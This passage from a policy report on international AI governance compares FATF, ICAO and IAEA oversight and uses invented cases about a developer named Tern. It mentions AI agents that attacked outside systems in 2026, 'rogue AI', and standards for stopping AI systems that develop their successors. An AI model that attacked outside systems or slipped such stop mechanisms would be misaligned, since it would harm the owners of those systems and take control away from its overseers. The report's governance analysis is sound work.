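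The opposite danger is that risk builds up gradually. Boeing strengthened its MCAS software through a series of design changes that the safety assessment did not reflect, and the GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked harmless. Even the nuclear rule has this weakness, because it compares each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones. An operator could in principle make several "minimal" increases in risk that together amounted to more. Nuclear plants change slowly enough for inspectors to notice such a buildup, but AI models may change too quickly.

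The best protection is a limit on the total change since the last full review, like the 44 points in Tern's plan. The company can use up that margin in one step or in ten. The limit fails if the test leaves something out, so the scheduled review should look for abilities the test does not cover rather than simply repeat the test.

Such a limit also makes better use of scarce reviewers. Under the plan, only three of Tern's six changes that year went to the regulator: the laboratory software, the new permissions for staff, and the training that took the score past the limit.

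## International review of national regulators

A national regulator may lack staff, favour the industry it oversees, or care little about harm in other countries. An international body could guard against these problems by reviewing whether the state has adequate laws, a capable regulator and a record of enforcement, and leave oversight of companies to that regulator. International reviews in finance and civil aviation work this way. Alternatively, the body could send its own inspectors to the sites where the dangerous work happens, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. Both methods go further than the nuclear safety convention, whose members only discuss each other's reports. Neither lets an international body fine companies directly, as the European Commission can.

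In the invented dispute over Tern's model, an inspector at Tern would check which version the company had tested, while a team reviewing Averna would ask whether its regulator routinely makes such checks.

### How the Financial Action Task Force grades countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Trager (2026), a governance researcher at Oxford writing in *Foreign Affairs*, notes that the G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It checks them through *mutual evaluation*:

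1. The country sends a written account of its laws and institutions.
2. Assessors from other governments study the account, then visit for two or three weeks to question officials, police and bankers.
3. They grade the country on 40 recommendations, which mostly concern its laws and powers, and on eleven outcomes, such as whether its authorities actually prosecute launderers and confiscate their money.
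4. The members discuss the draft, and the FATF publishes the final report.

The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that the grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a deadline. Bulgaria, Monaco and two others left it in October 2026, after completing their action plans and passing an on-site visit. The blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks its members to check transactions with these countries more closely and, for Iran and North Korea, to take countermeasures.

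The FATF cannot fine anyone, so the penalty for being listed comes from banks. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a risky client may face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars. Many banks therefore stop doing business in listed countries altogether, although the FATF does not ask them to apply extra checks to every customer connected with a grey-listed country.

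The best-known estimate of the cost comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, who studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing cut inflows of foreign investment and lending by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, or $7.6 billion for a country with an economy of $100 billion. They adjusted for many other influences, but listed countries have weaknesses that might have put investors off anyway. The study also left out rich countries, so it is a poor guide to what a listing would cost the United States.

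A penalty of this size gives governments a strong reason to pass the required laws but a weaker one to apply them. The FATF added the eleven outcomes to its evaluations in 2013 because good laws did not guarantee good results. In its 2022 stocktaking report, it found that 76 per cent of countries had put its recommendations into law satisfactorily, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still failed to act effectively.

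In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow international standards requiring them to identify their customers. The researchers posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in about 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for none. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

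The FATF has limited influence over its most powerful member, the United States. In 2016 it criticised the country for letting people form companies without recording the real owners. *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the next review, ten years later, praised a "mature and highly capable" system but still found "longstanding gaps" in corporate transparency. The FATF has never put the United States on its grey or black list. An international reviewer of AI regulators with the same habit would be strict with countries that have no frontier developers and lenient with the two that have most of them.

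### Civil aviation's move to continuous monitoring

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the standards for international flying. Since 1999 it has audited states to see whether each one can supervise its own airlines, airports and pilots. It does not inspect airlines itself. Auditors ask several hundred questions, such as whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors and can make an airline correct a fault. A state's score is the percentage of questions with a satisfactory answer.

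If a state lets an airline fly without meeting the minimum standards and does not correct the problem promptly, ICAO can publish a warning called a *significant safety concern*. Thailand received one in June 2015, after auditors found that its regulator had not certified its airlines properly. ICAO did not ground any airlines. As in finance, other countries imposed the penalties. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and began certifying its airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

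At first, ICAO audited states in turn, and a full cycle took about six years. A state could pass its audit, lose half its inspectors the following month, and keep its good score for years. In 2010 ICAO's members agreed to replace the cycle with continuous monitoring, which took full effect in 2013. States now update their answers to audit questions online and report progress on their corrective plans. ICAO uses this and information from other organisations to decide which states to visit. It may carry out a full audit or check only the faults a state says it has fixed.

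Continuous monitoring relies heavily on what states report about themselves, and it assesses the regulator in general, not its individual decisions. In 2007 ICAO's auditors scored the United States well above the world average, but the US regulator, the FAA, later certified the 737 MAX without understanding the plane's MCAS software.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) adapted these models in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposing an international AI organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or AI models. Its members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to such jurisdictions, and a country might have to adopt both measures to be certified. Without these restrictions, a developer could train its model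 in a lax country and sell it through a strict one.

If Averna lost its certificate, Belmor would refuse Tern's model and cars from a third country that were designed with the model's help. The cars' manufacturer would then have a reason to drop Tern, and Tern would have a reason to press Averna's government to regulate better.

Trager's article of December 2026 develops the idea after a year in which AI agents attacked outside systems. He sees little hope that the United States and China will soon sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. But he thinks governments could create a standards body within months through a summit declaration, as they created the FATF. It would work as follows:

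- **Standards.** Members would agree on safety rules. For example, they could require companies to accept monitoring and outside evaluation, ban models that pose severe biological risks, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict oversight and with a way to stop them.
- **National law.** Each member would write the standards into its own law and enforce them against its own companies.
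- **Certification.** The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not.
- **Trade.** Members would share AI technology only with countries that met the standards.

The body would monitor compliance without inspecting companies, using data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers and information that leading developers agree to share directly. Trager expects adoption to be easy to verify because laws are public. Anyone could check from abroad, for instance, whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents.

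The FATF had to look beyond whether countries adopted laws, because countries passed laws that they did not apply. A foreign official could not learn from reading SB 53 whether the risk thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are any good. Data from computing suppliers would help more, because it could reveal a large training run that a national regulator had missed, though not how dangerous the resulting model was. To be worth much, a certificate would also need something like the FATF's visits, in which assessors question officials and examine how they handled particular cases. Assessors who sampled Averna's file on Tern might well notice the date of the trial.

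Certification does not determine whether the developer or the regulator makes the first judgement on a model. A country could meet the standards either way, as long as outsiders evaluated the models and someone could stop a model.

### Inspectors on the site

The IAEA depends on national regulators in its work on nuclear safety, but under a separate system of *safeguards*, its own inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors visit, measure the material and compare it with the accounts, and they rely on seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If the plutonium is ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within a month. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can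 report it to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors who see only what a state declares can miss a secret nuclear programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been working towards a bomb while passing regular inspections of its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states may choose to accept. It entitles the agency to more information and to access at short notice, normally 24 hours but as little as two for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting.

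In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution had faded within a year because AI's problems were too varied and relations between the major powers too difficult. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three arrangements: limiting the spread of the technology, verifying what each country does with it, and giving an international body a monopoly on it. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which arrangement was most feasible.

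The incidents of 2026 revived interest in inspection. A post on the blog Continuations proposes accounting for advanced chips as the IAEA accounts for uranium, since the chips pass through a few points in the supply chain. It also proposes creating a body to inspect data centres routinely and at short notice.

Counting chips would show how much computing power a company has, but inspectors would need much more access to learn what the company had trained, and more still to judge whether the resulting model was safe. Eight kilograms of plutonium is dangerous whoever holds it, whereas compute is only a rough guide to a model's danger. Model weights are also harder to track than plutonium, because an employee could copy them to another country overnight without moving any chips.

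Another weakness of the nuclear precedent is that IAEA safeguards are compulsory mainly for states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading AI countries, but the IAEA has never been able to require inspections of the nuclear powers.

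### The appeals of 2026

| Proposal | Who backed it | Who was missing | What the international body would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's forum (July) | Sam Altman, in a newspaper article | It was not a statement for others to sign | Set standards, analyse risks, and give access to AI to those who follow the rules |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September) | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list | Set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |
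| Scientists' open letter (October) | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | It came from individuals, not governments | Oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents |

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported in May that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, supported a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. Sam Altman set out his version in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his hope that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and reduce the commercial pressure to race. His models were aviation rules, financial standards and the IAEA.

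The most forceful part of Altman's plan was that the forum would make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. This would reward compliance, as Trager's trade rules would, but leave the reward largely under American control. The June order against Anthropic's models had just cut off users in allied countries that had broken no rule, so a government considering joining would want to know who could take its access away.

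By September OpenAI was asking for less. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted existing AI safety institutes in countries such as Japan, Kenya and Britain to develop common standards under American leadership. The standards would cover how much AI research companies have automated, which automated processes should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify incidents. OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. It cited aviation and financial stability as precedents. However, ICAO and the FATF also grade governments, and a bad grade is expensive, so standards that a government can ignore without penalty would have much less effect.

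OpenAI published that proposal on 21 September, the same day Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the leaders' statement. The text is on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They ask companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and ask governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents.

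They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, but the statement does not mention inspectors. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds at which states would meet. Britain's absence was notable because its AI Security Institute would be an obvious source of expertise for the new body.

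The scientists, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, focused on testing inside companies. They wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which is based on a Reuters story. The international register of incidents would eventually become public. Days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Her claim is hard to accept after the attack on Hugging Face, given the Act's gap on internal models.

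France published its own appeal on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They cite the September statement as part of the groundwork.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks such appeals waste time. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes the group's director, Matthias Spielkamp, who argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. He thinks the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing the AI Act and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that existing law is of some use. But governments can enforce it while they negotiate, and it would not let Belmor's government stop Tern from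 selling its model in Averna.

### If Washington or Beijing refuses

The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at about 5 per cent. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out about nine-tenths of that capacity. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives made this appeal on 23 September, while President Trump rejected a global approach.

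China and the United States each have reason to fear that the other would cheat on an AI pause. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze without a way to confirm Beijing's compliance, or whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American military protection with restraining the rest.

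India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test. Inspection therefore worked better on countries that accepted it than these four cases suggest. This is little comfort for AI, where the countries that might refuse inspection are the ones with the most advanced models.

Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries could reach an agreement without trust. She argues that neither government gains if it loses control of its own systems. They could agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on steps that each would slow or pause when the signs appeared. Since perfect verification is impossible, the aim would be to make cheating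 "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that both sides preferred to comply.

A foreign government might be able to see some of Wagman's signs, such as unusual growth in chip use. How far a company has automated its research is visible mainly to its own staff, so the agreement would still need evaluators inside the companies. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions about nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, described tentative American outreach to China, including a possible hotline.

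Other countries could also press the leading AI countries by making access to their markets and supplies conditional on safety. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join a standards body if their trading partners did. He points out that the Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan essential materials. Of these five, only the Netherlands and Germany had leaders among the first signatories of the September statement. Withholding exports would also cost the suppliers money and invite retaliation.

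An invented example shows when market access alone might persuade a country to join. Suppose its AI developers sell $300 billion of services a year at a 30 per cent profit, and make a fifth of those sales in certified countries. Losing those customers would cost them 0.3 × $60 billion = $18 billion a year. If meeting the standards cost $5 billion a year, the developers would want their government to join. But if the government also believed that joining would sacrifice a strategic lead worth $50 billion a year, the full cost would be $55 billion. Certified countries would then have to buy about 61 per cent of the developers' services before exclusion cost more than joining.

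Conditional access should therefore work well on companies and on governments that mainly want exports, but less well on a government that sees AI as a military contest. Customers would suffer too, as British hospitals and banks did when they lost Fable 5 in June 2026. Middle powers could reduce that harm by pooling money and computing capacity to build a fallback, as the Korea Times article suggests. The EU's AI Act already makes access conditional for individual companies, wherever they are based. Extending the condition to whole countries would put more pressure on their governments, but it would also punish careful developers for their regulator's failings.

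### Protecting secrets

An inspector who can examine a frontier model could help steal it, and an international agency would probably employ people from rival countries. The IAEA, which has some experience with this problem, lets a state reject individual inspectors. During a visit under the Additional Protocol, the state may also cover sensitive equipment, as long as the inspectors can still do their job.

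Inspectors can protect secrets more easily at a uranium enrichment plant than at a frontier AI company. At the plant, they can measure the material that goes in and comes out without seeing the design of the centrifuges. At the AI company, what they need to inspect is often the secret itself. A secure testing environment would protect the model's weights, but inspectors would learn less about how the model works and might not know whether it was the company's strongest.

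Reviewing the state's regulator exposes fewer secrets because assessors mainly need to see its powers, staff and sample decisions, with sensitive parts removed. That is a strong reason to start with this kind of review. However, assessors would depend on the regulator's honesty about the material they could not see, and a captured regulator would have a clear incentive to hide its worst cases.

### Keeping certificates up to date

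The FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Trager cites as proof that a standards body can move fast. But the FATF can take years to check whether countries follow its rules. Its last two full evaluations of the United States were ten years apart.

AI regulation changes too quickly for reviews at long intervals. A certification of the United States in January 2026 would have predated the June executive order, the order against Anthropic's models, the break-in at Hugging Face and the White House Accord. ICAO's continuous monitoring would work better, with a new review whenever a country changed its law, cut its testing staff or had a serious incident. It would also help to certify things that change slowly, such as whether the regulator can stop a model, see models in internal use and require an answer to a foreign warning. Tests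 of particular dangers could then change without a new certificate.

International review would need common measurements early on. The Korea Times article reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but that no common benchmark exists. Without one, assessors could not tell whether two regulators were holding their companies to the same standard.

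An AI body would have an advantage over ICAO, which has to monitor 193 states. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so it could monitor each of them closely all year. It could also use what it learned to decide how much to defer to a country when a neighbour challenged one of that country's decisions. For example, it would defer to Averna's regulator only while that regulator's latest assessment was good.
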